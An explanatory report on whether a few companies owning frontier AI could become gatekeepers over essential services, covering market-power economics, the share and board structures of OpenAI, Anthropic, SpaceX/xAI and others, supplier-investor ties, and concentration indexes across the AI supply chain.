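# Concentrated ownership of advanced AI and gatekeeper power over essential services

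## The argument and the economic ideas behind it

A few companies own the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they mostly rent out access instead of handing the systems over. If businesses, hospitals and governments come to need these systems for ordinary work, the owners may get to decide what everyone else pays and the conditions under which they operate. Such a company would be a gatekeeper, a supplier or intermediary that others must go through to reach an essential input or their own customers. Colville (2026) raises this worry about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, such as booking a restaurant or comparing health insurance plans. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville warns that a monopoly in agents, or a market with only a few suppliers, could put "extraordinary power" into the hands of a small number of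 private corporations.

People who study the industry disagree about whether it will become a monopoly. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the market for AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found "fierce competition" in November 2024, but also reasons to doubt that it would last. The disagreement depends on a few ideas from economics, which can be explained with the example of a small town.

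### A town with one bridge

Suppose a town on a river has only one bridge, and it is privately owned. Letting one more lorry across costs the owner about 10 cents in wear. This is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. But a 10-cent toll would never repay the builder. Covering construction, upkeep and a normal return for investors takes a toll of $1. If several bridges competed, tolls would settle near $1 in the long run, but the single owner charges $5.

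Of that $5, $4 is rent, which in economics means income beyond what it took to bring an asset or service into use. Market power is the ability to hold the toll at $5 without losing too many crossings. The $1 toll contains no rent, even though it is ten times the marginal cost, the cost of one more crossing. A price far above marginal cost is therefore weak evidence of rent in a business that spends heavily before its first sale, such as AI. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra model in 2023 cost $130 million. A year later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was charging $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from its GPT-4o model.

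The toll a bridge owner can charge depends on travellers' outside option, the best alternative they have if they don't use the bridge. If that alternative is a ferry that charges $6, the owner can charge nearly $6. If the ferry charges $1.50, the owner has hardly any market power, even with the only bridge in town.

The town's baker pays the bridge toll to bring in flour and sells bread to the townspeople. The bridge owner is the upstream firm because it sells an input. The baker is downstream because it buys that input and sells nearer to the final user. If the bridge owner also opens a bakery, it can charge the rival baker a higher toll or hold up the flour until noon. It can also turn back the delivery van of a newspaper that criticised it, which is a more serious problem for the town than the toll.

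### How companies sell AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers need to train a model and run it for customers.

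Developers of frontier models usually keep the parameters on servers they own or rent. The customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), the model produces an answer, and the developer bills for the amount of text. The customer has no copy of the model and loses access to it if the developer closes the account. The developer can also raise the price or change the conditions at short notice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible future in which taking part in society requires AI systems "locked behind APIs and controlled by a handful of corporations".

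The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough compute can download them and run the model without the developer's permission. Some licences still set a few conditions. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users. Open-weight models are free to download, but users still have to pay for the compute to run them.

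The AI industry has several layers. Chip makers sell to data-centre owners, who sell computing to model developers, who sell access to companies that build applications for schools or clinics. Some companies operate in more than one layer. Google, for example, designs chips, trains models and builds those models into its office software. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the underlying infrastructure determines whether entrepreneurs or a few large firms decide the future of applications.

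### The chain of argument

The case for worrying about gatekeepers in AI has six steps:

1. AI can do a growing share of cognitive work, the work people do with their heads.
2. AI therefore becomes an input to most production.
3. Only a few parties can supply AI that is good enough.
4. Buyers have no good alternative to those suppliers.
5. The owners can therefore set prices and conditions.
6. Economic control becomes political control.

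Any of the six steps can fail, and the following sections cover them in turn. They are worth examining separately because the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 90% per step, it is about 53%. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates. A step can also hold in part, for example for chips but not for models, or for hospitals but not for bakeries.

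Forecasts from 2024 of what AI could do differed widely. Korinek and Vipra cite a paper by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of up to 49% of workers, once companies had made the necessary investments. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected generative AI to add only 0.07% a year to growth over the coming decade. If Acemoglu is right, they write, market concentration in AI will be "a footnote in economic history". AI has improved a great deal since then, so that outcome is now less likely.

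AI could become very capable without most production depending on it. The banks and consultancies that Korinek and Vipra quote thought AI might underpin 7 to 10% of world output within a decade, which is an enormous market but far from most production. At the other extreme, artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform any cognitive task a human can, and Korinek and Vipra write that the market for these models "would be the entire economy". How much the rest of the argument matters depends heavily on where the world ends up between these two cases.

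The number of suppliers has already changed once. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technological lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, though the frontier had also advanced, so this count does not show how many laboratories were at the frontier. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how innovation can lower the barriers to new firms but can also give successful firms advantages of scale.

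The answer also depends on which layer of the supply chain one looks at. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in that chain, finds that models are the least concentrated layer and that concentration rises at each step upstream. Leading-edge lithography, which prints the finest circuits onto chips, is near the far end. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines for it. A buyer can therefore have a wide choice of models that all depend on the same few firms further upstream.

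Even where suppliers are few, buyers may be able to switch. In the November 2024 ranking that Korinek and Vipra used, in which people judged pairs of answers without a fixed marking scheme, OpenAI's leading model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's, so a customer who disliked one could have taken the other. Open-weight models give buyers more choice, and *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, counts them among the forces that might spread the gains more widely. But open-weight models also need compute to run. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* raises the possibility that spending on data centres is creating "the ultimate bottleneck" in compute, which would weaken both rival suppliers and open-weight models as alternatives.

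Having few suppliers does not always lead to high prices, either. Two bridges may be enough to bring the toll down if their owners compete. According to Korinek and Vipra, many observers in late 2024 thought that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers undercut one another until the price equals the marginal cost. Customers benefit while it lasts, but such prices do not recover the cost of developing the models, just as the 10-cent toll never pays for the bridge. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

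The step from economic to political control is the least automatic of the six. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) holds that market power can become "a form of private governance", but it also grants that large firms speed up innovation and make sophisticated tools widely available, and that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. Nearly every business needs electricity, for example, but American utility law, as Korinek and Vipra explain, forbids suppliers to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers. Under such rules, a supplier can be indispensable and still have little say over how its customers live or vote. That is harder to ensure when the supplier has enough influence to shape the rules.

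### Three claims that people run together

People who worry about AI and concentration may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that AI suppliers earn monopoly profits. In the town example, those profits are the $4 of rent on each crossing. The claim is true only if competition is weak, because enough rival bridges would eliminate that rent.

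People who warn about concentrated ownership of AI may mean that owners of capital in general gain at workers' expense. This can happen even under intense competition. Suppose fifty companies offer identical AI bookkeeping at cost, for the equivalent of $3 an hour. None of them earns a monopoly profit, but a bookkeeper who used to earn $30 an hour can no longer find work at that wage. Part of the money that used to be wages now goes to the owners of chips, data centres and power stations, and part stays with customers, who pay less. Whether workers as a whole lose depends on what other work they find and how much they gain from lower prices. Conversely, a monopolist whose AI made workers more productive could collect large rents while wages rose.

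Or they may mean that a few people gain power over institutions and decide matters that would otherwise be left to voters, courts or parliaments. Profit helps but is not essential. A developer that loses money every quarter can still cut off a ministry that relies on its model, while a company with a patent on one medicine may earn monopoly profits for years and gain little power over anything else.

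Carvalho makes a related distinction in a footnote. The route from market power to political power depends on how well the leading AI companies can keep competitors from catching up. The same essay describes two other dangers that don't depend on this, which are that elites who no longer need human workers lose their reason to maintain democratic institutions, and that people stop investing in skills because AI outcompetes them. Cheap AI from many suppliers would block the market-power route but would not prevent the other two dangers.

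Surveys can blur the distinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Those with relevant expertise put the chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% on average (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) if companies and governments added no new precautions, and at 11% if they took pragmatic ones. Of all the experts, 23.5% placed it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

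The item's full name, however, was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms. An expert who feared overcharging could therefore have given the same answer as one who feared dictatorship. The 18% figure is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it gives little help in deciding which of the three claims deserves action.

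All three claims differ from the fear that AI will escape human control. In each, the AI may do exactly what its owners want, and the danger comes from what they want and who can stop them. Carvalho calls this "Humans vs Humans". The two fears can lead to opposite policies. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want it in very few, very careful hands, and Korinek and Vipra accept that publishing the parameters of highly capable models may at some point carry safety risks. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher who worries about power in the hands of "a few entities or the AI itself", accepts that the risks are real but argues that no single party should have a monopoly on intelligence.

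### Where the idea comes from

The town with one bridge resembles St. Louis in the 1890s. Twenty-four railway lines met there, and a bridge over the Mississippi cost too much for each railway to build its own. An association belonging to some of the railways held the existing bridge, then gained control of the ferry company and a second bridge. In 1912 the U.S. Supreme Court found that this history showed an intent "to close the door to competition", and later courts built on the case in deciding when the owner of an essential facility must share it.

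OpenAI, one of the AI companies concerned, raised the issue early. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) traces the company's founding promises about AGI to its 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so an owner of AGI would have a great deal to sell.

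Korinek and Vipra analyzed the concern in terms of market structure, first in a 2023 draft and then in a November 2024 version. In the later version, they argue that concentration in a market for AGI would probably lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. In January 2025, Carvalho described a deliberately extreme scenario in which AI companies can pressure whole countries by denying them access.

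By April 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was describing the danger in similar terms. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) said that power could be held by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or, in a decentralised way, by people, and that OpenAI wanted the latter. It also called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, but proposed no mechanism. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that this alternative offered users access but left out a market with many competing providers. In the town example, everyone could cross the bridge cheaply, but it would still have one owner.

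## Finding out who owns and controls the leading AI companies

The owner of the bridge in the earlier example collects the profits, sets the toll and can turn a van away. In a company, these powers often belong to different people, so anyone who wants to know who "owns" an AI developer has four things to find out:

1. Who has a claim on the profits?
2. Who has the votes at shareholder meetings?
3. Who appoints the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive and approve major deals?
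4. Who could cut off something the company needs, such as computing or access to customers?

For American companies, securities filings usually cover profits, votes and directors. Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1, which must describe each class of share and name the largest holders. Dependence on suppliers is harder to establish, because companies only partly disclose the contracts that create it.

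### How a tenth of the shares can carry half the votes

Many technology companies have dual-class shares, meaning some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and other investors own the remaining 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, but receives only 10% of any profit the company pays out.

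If a shareholder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, and those shares carry *k* votes each while all others carry one, the shareholder has *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. At ten votes per share, the shareholder needs just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority.

A founder with a majority this small can lose control when the company raises money by selling shares. If it sells 11 new one-vote shares, the founder has 100 of 201 votes, or 49.8%. If the new shares have no votes, the founder stays at 52.6%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares and together have a little over half of the votes.

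Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), which uses Meta as a comparison. The two figures are consistent, since a 13% holder with ten votes per share would have 59.9% of the votes if all other shares carried one vote each.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is now also an AI company because it acquired the frontier developer xAI, which had just merged with the social network X, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, Musk held 12.3% of its one-vote shares and 93.6% of its ten-vote shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). Those percentages imply that he owned about half of all the shares. Fortune (2026) describes a protest letter in which fund overseers put his stake lower, at 42%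 of the equity and 79% of the votes. By either estimate, Musk has far more than half the votes. In early 2024, he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, which he called "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned."

In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had dual-class shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. For shareholders, this is a fair argument for letting founders keep control, but the returns don't measure how that control affects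 customers or the public, who own no shares.

### Who appoints the directors

Even a majority of all votes may not be enough to choose a company's board. At SpaceX, whoever holds most of the ten-vote shares can elect most of the directors, according to the company's *S-1/A*, its amended registration statement. So Musk would still choose most of the board if new one-vote shares pushed him below half of the combined vote. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and the fund overseers pointed out that he can lose those posts only if he votes against himself.

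Special rights let the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoint every director of OpenAI's operating company and replace any of them at any time, even though the other shareholders could together outvote it. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that after the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the operating company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

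The Foundation's control is less independent than this sounds, because nearly the same people sit on both boards and so largely supervise themselves. At the reorganisation, all but one of the Foundation's directors also became directors of the operating company, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. One of them was to leave the company's board within a year.

A board's legal powers can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to him and his staff. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

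Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides control between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The share keeps that percentage however many shares Anthropic issues and however many of their own the founders give away, whereas founders of an ordinary dual-class company lose control if they sell enough shares. Lichtenberg reports that the founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly a tenth of the company between them, and have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

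However, the founders' majority elects only three of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. The trust has places for five trustees, and the sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so shareholders have no say over the people who elect most of the board.

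It is less clear how much the trust could do against the founders' wishes. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Finding out who controls the company therefore requires knowing who appoints the directors, who chooses the people making those appointments, and who can change the rules.

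The Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models, has a different arrangement with a similar effect. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong and carry one vote each, but the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers who choose their own new members, has the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the board. If shareholders reject a nominee, the Partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. Because this power doesn't depend on share classes, someone who checked only those would think Alibaba was the most shareholder-friendly of these companies.

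### What a stock-market listing changes

Two of these developers went public in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each. Once a company is listed, almost anyone with a brokerage account can buy a claim on its future profits, whereas the company largely decided who could invest before then.

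Buyers of Anthropic's shares did not get control of it. All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, and the company warned their holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share. Lichtenberg explains that it then follows the split among Class A holders. The listing gave the founders more power, because Anthropic created the Class F share for it. The trust kept its right to elect most of the board.

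Anthropic and SpaceX count as "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules because one holder or group at each has most of the votes for directors. This exempts them from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

A listing makes a company easier to examine. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's share classes comes from documents it had to file. OpenAI's listing was still only a possibility in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). An official who wants to know who owns OpenAI has to combine the company's web page with the filings of its investors and its foundation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) covers one such disclosure, which valued the Foundation's holding at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and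 $26.8 billion in rights to more.

### Investors that are also suppliers

Microsoft owned about 25% of OpenAI in June 2026, according to its latest annual report, slightly less than before because OpenAI had raised money from other investors. The stake gives Microsoft no right to appoint OpenAI's directors, and Microsoft's accounts treat OpenAI as an investment rather than a subsidiary. But in the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue. That is about twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had invested by then, though Microsoft bore the cost of the computing it supplied.

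A January 2025 report by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, examined three partnerships of this kind: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares and rights to part of the developers' revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, to control some decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $10 billion and the developer spends $8 billion of it on that company's computing, the cloud company gains a large customer as well as a stake, and the developer builds its systems around that supplier.

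The FTC staff worried that such deals could make it more expensive for developers to switch cloud providers, and could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. The partners might also learn technical and business secrets that rivals could not learn. The staff did not conclude that the companies had broken the law.

Developers have since spread their dependence over more suppliers. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft's October 2025 agreement gave it access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. In April 2026 the two companies changed their terms so that OpenAI could also use Amazon's cloud, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, although OpenAI has committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Having a second cloud supplier makes a developer harder to threaten,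 but OpenAI would still find it hard to abandon a commitment of that size.

Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing, directly or through partners. After the two sales, Amazon had 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares. All of these supplier-investors hold Class N shares, which earn the same profits as ordinary shares but have no general vote. Google's purchase agreement also set an ownership threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and any money that would have taken Google above it would have gone into a note instead of shares.

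Their contracts give these investors influence that their shares do not. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached delivery milestones. It has paid half, and the rest depends on the milestones. Other agreements set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing, or what happens if it fails to pay rent for equipment. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

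Suppliers can also control an AI company's access to customers. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by cloud companies, up from 11% in 2023. The marketplaces bill the customers, take a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Anthropic also pays SpaceX, another competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing.

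Cloud companies also depend on the AI developers they supply. A cloud company that cut off Anthropic or OpenAI would lose one of its largest customers and damage its own investment. A threat to cut off a developer is most credible when the cloud company has other buyers waiting for the same chips and the developer has no other supplier.

### Reading the evidence without counting the wrong thing

| Company | Claim on profits | General votes | Directors | Could withhold something it needs |
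|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation 26% (October 2025); Microsoft about 25% (June 2026); employees and other investors | Foundation has special voting rights | Foundation appoints all | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%; Google 13.4%; founders roughly 10%; public and others | Founders 50.1%; all Class A holders 49.9% | Trust elects 4 of 7; general vote elects 3 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, chip suppliers |
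| Alphabet | Mostly outside investors | Page and Brin, a little over half | General vote | Outside chip factories |
| Meta | Zuckerberg about 13%; others | Zuckerberg about 60% | General vote | Chip suppliers |
| SpaceX/xAI | Musk 42% to about 50%; others | Musk 79% to 85% | Musk, through ten-vote shares | Chip suppliers |
| Alibaba | Mostly outside investors | One vote per share | Partnership nominates a majority | Chip suppliers, many of them foreign |

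An investor's control over an AI company doesn't always match the size of its stake. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation own almost equal parts of OpenAI, but only the Foundation can replace the board. Amazon has a larger claim on Anthropic's profits than all seven founders together, but it has no general vote. Amazon is still more than a passive investor, because Anthropic needs its computing and sells through its marketplace.

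Another mistake is to count brands instead of owners. A hospital that buys both ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot may believe it has two independent suppliers, but Microsoft builds OpenAI's technology into Copilot. If OpenAI's models failed or OpenAI withdrew them, the hospital could have trouble with both products.

Google has interests in three apparently separate developers. It makes the Gemini models and owns 13.4% of Anthropic, and one of its executives, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. If a customer worth $100 in profit leaves Google for Anthropic, and Anthropic earns the same $100, Google's share of that profit is $13.40. Google also earns money when Anthropic rents its computing. It still has good reason to compete for the customer, but less than if it had no financial ties to Anthropic. Counting Gemini,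 Claude and xAI's Grok as wholly independent competitors therefore makes the industry look somewhat more competitive than it is.

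## Measuring concentration and judging whether it will last

Google's stake in Anthropic makes the two companies slightly softer rivals, but a customer can still choose between them. How much that choice is worth depends on how many other suppliers there are and how large each one is. Competition authorities usually summarise this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent:

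HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10% score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of same-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 3.3. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the firm with 40% contributes sixteen times as much to the total as the firm with 10%.

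If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. The rise is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares (2 × 20 × 10 = 400). American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. In such a market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is harmful unless the companies show otherwise.

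A high concentration index doesn't prove that a firm has market power. A firm may have 60% of a market because its product is better, and it may lose that share as soon as it raises prices. A low index can also be misleading, usually because someone has defined the market too broadly.

### Which market to measure

Suppose eighteen companies sell AI models. Sixteen each have 5% of all usage. The other two, which make the only frontier models, have 12% and 8%. The HHI for all models is 608, which would not worry any authority. But a drug company with research that only a frontier model can do has just two possible suppliers. They split frontier usage 60/40, so the HHI for that tier is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200.

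Both figures are correct, but they apply to different customers. A bakery that uses AI to answer emails can buy from any of the eighteen companies, so the first figure applies to it, while the second applies to the drug company. The market's boundary is where customers would find it hard to substitute something else, and finding it takes evidence about customers as well as suppliers.

### Concentration at each layer of the supply chain

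In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu used data available in July 2026 to calculate the HHI for each layer of the AI supply chain. The last column below shows how many equal-sized firms would produce the same HHI.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Same-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
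| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. Most of these figures are minimums, because Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms listed separately in the data. TSMC's 90% share of packaging contributes 8,100 by itself, and the index would be 8,200 if a single rival had the remaining 10%. Akimitsu gives no index for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, but one firm supplies about 86% of them, which implies an index of at least 7,396.

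High concentration far upstream can threaten supply without making AI much more expensive. If an input accounts for 0.1% of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises the product's cost by only about 0.1%. China makes about 99% of the world's primary supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, but the price of gallium hardly affects the price of a chip. The danger is that the supply stops. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Accelerators, by contrast, make up a large part of the cost of a data centre, so their supplier could do damage by raising prices as well as by refusing to sell.

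Models look much more concentrated when Akimitsu groups their developers by country. The country concentration index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, while the index for individual developers stayed near 500. The 2026 figure is less reliable because it covers only 23 models released by July. The 2025 figures are more reliable because they cover 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of these and American ones 68, which puts the country index at a little over 4,000.

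The country index is a poor guide to prices, since Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with each other. It is more useful for judging the risk of losing access, because one government can restrict all the developers in its territory at once.

### Why usage, revenue and capability disagree

The figure of 1,150 for models is the one people are most likely to quote, but it has the weakest data behind it. It comes from one day's traffic, on 20 July 2026, through OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers one standard connection to hundreds of models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenRouter's customers can also name a second model to take over if the first fails. This makes switching unusually easy for them. One of the heaviest users in that paper's data was Chub AI, a site where people chat with fictional characters. OpenRouter's data also leaves out customers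 who buy models elsewhere, such as a hospital that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. They considered using OpenRouter's data but found its range of models and users too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that customers can't easily reach elsewhere. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of Hugging Face downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%, and much of the rest went to individuals and international groups.

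Download counts are also a flawed measure. A company may download a model once and run it a million times, or never run it. Many popular files are compressed or adapted versions of someone else's model, so the shares depend on whether downloads are credited to the person who adapted the model or the company that trained it. Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves, never appear on the site.

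Akimitsu's index of about 490 for individual developers is based on how many models each one releases, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with a hundred million users. A list of 164 "frontier" models in one year also includes many that are some way behind the best, so the index can't show how many developers are at the frontier in this report's stricter sense.

According to the most widely quoted figures, closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, and open models account for the rest. Brookings cites these figures, which come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech. The paper uses OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, so the 96% is a share of what OpenRouter's customers spent, not of the whole industry's revenue.

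The revenue figure follows from the usage figure and the difference in price. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which discusses the same data, closed models cost around six times as much per token. If 80 tokens go to closed models at a price of 6, and 20 go to open models at a price of 1, closed models collect 480 out of 500, or 96%. (The average prices that it quotes, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, are actually eight times apart, which would make the share 97%.)

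By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although the amount of text they processed was still growing. Chinese open-weight models had about 66%. The 80% figure is more than a year out of date. This doesn't mean that the American laboratories have lost the market, because if their models still cost six times as much as everything else on OpenRouter, 23% of the usage would bring them 64% of the money.

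Customers seem to use closed and open models for different work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, concludes that closed models attract high-value tasks and open models attract large volumes of cheap tasks. It also finds only a weak relationship between a model's price and its use, which would be strange if customers considered all models interchangeable.

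Open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones in the 2025 data, and switching to them would have saved customers an estimated $25 billion a year worldwide. Some customers probably stayed because switching takes time and money. Others may have had good reason to pay for a small difference in quality. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 36% of the time. For work like this, the second model is a poor substitute even at a sixth of the price.

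An official should therefore choose the measure that fits the concern. Revenue is the best guide to who can pay for the next generation of models. Usage is a better guide to whose failure would disrupt the most work, provided that the data cover the customers in question. Capability matters most to customers like the drug company, who can do their work only with the best model.

None of these measures shows how often the leader changes. A market where the same firm has held a 40% share for ten years can have the same HHI as one where a different firm holds 40% every year, but the second is far less worrying. For this reason, Reiko Aoki of the Japan Fair Trade Commission proposes a "dashboard" in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026) that tracks market power, the entry and growth of new firms, innovation, changes in rank, switching, and access to strategic inputs. The weight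 of each indicator would vary by technology and over time.

### What could keep a leader ahead

Like the bridge, a frontier model is expensive to build and cheap to use once more, which favours large suppliers. If a developer spends *F* on research and training, and each unit of output costs *c* to produce, the average cost of *q* units is *F*/*q* + *c*. If *F* is $10 billion and *c* is $2, a developer that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $3. A rival with an equally good model that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $12. The larger developer can charge $4 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose heavily at that price.

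The cost of staying at the frontier limits how many developers can survive. If customers together pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support at most four developers. If that spending doubles and the market doesn't grow, it can support at most two. The limit rises or falls depending on whether the market or the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster.

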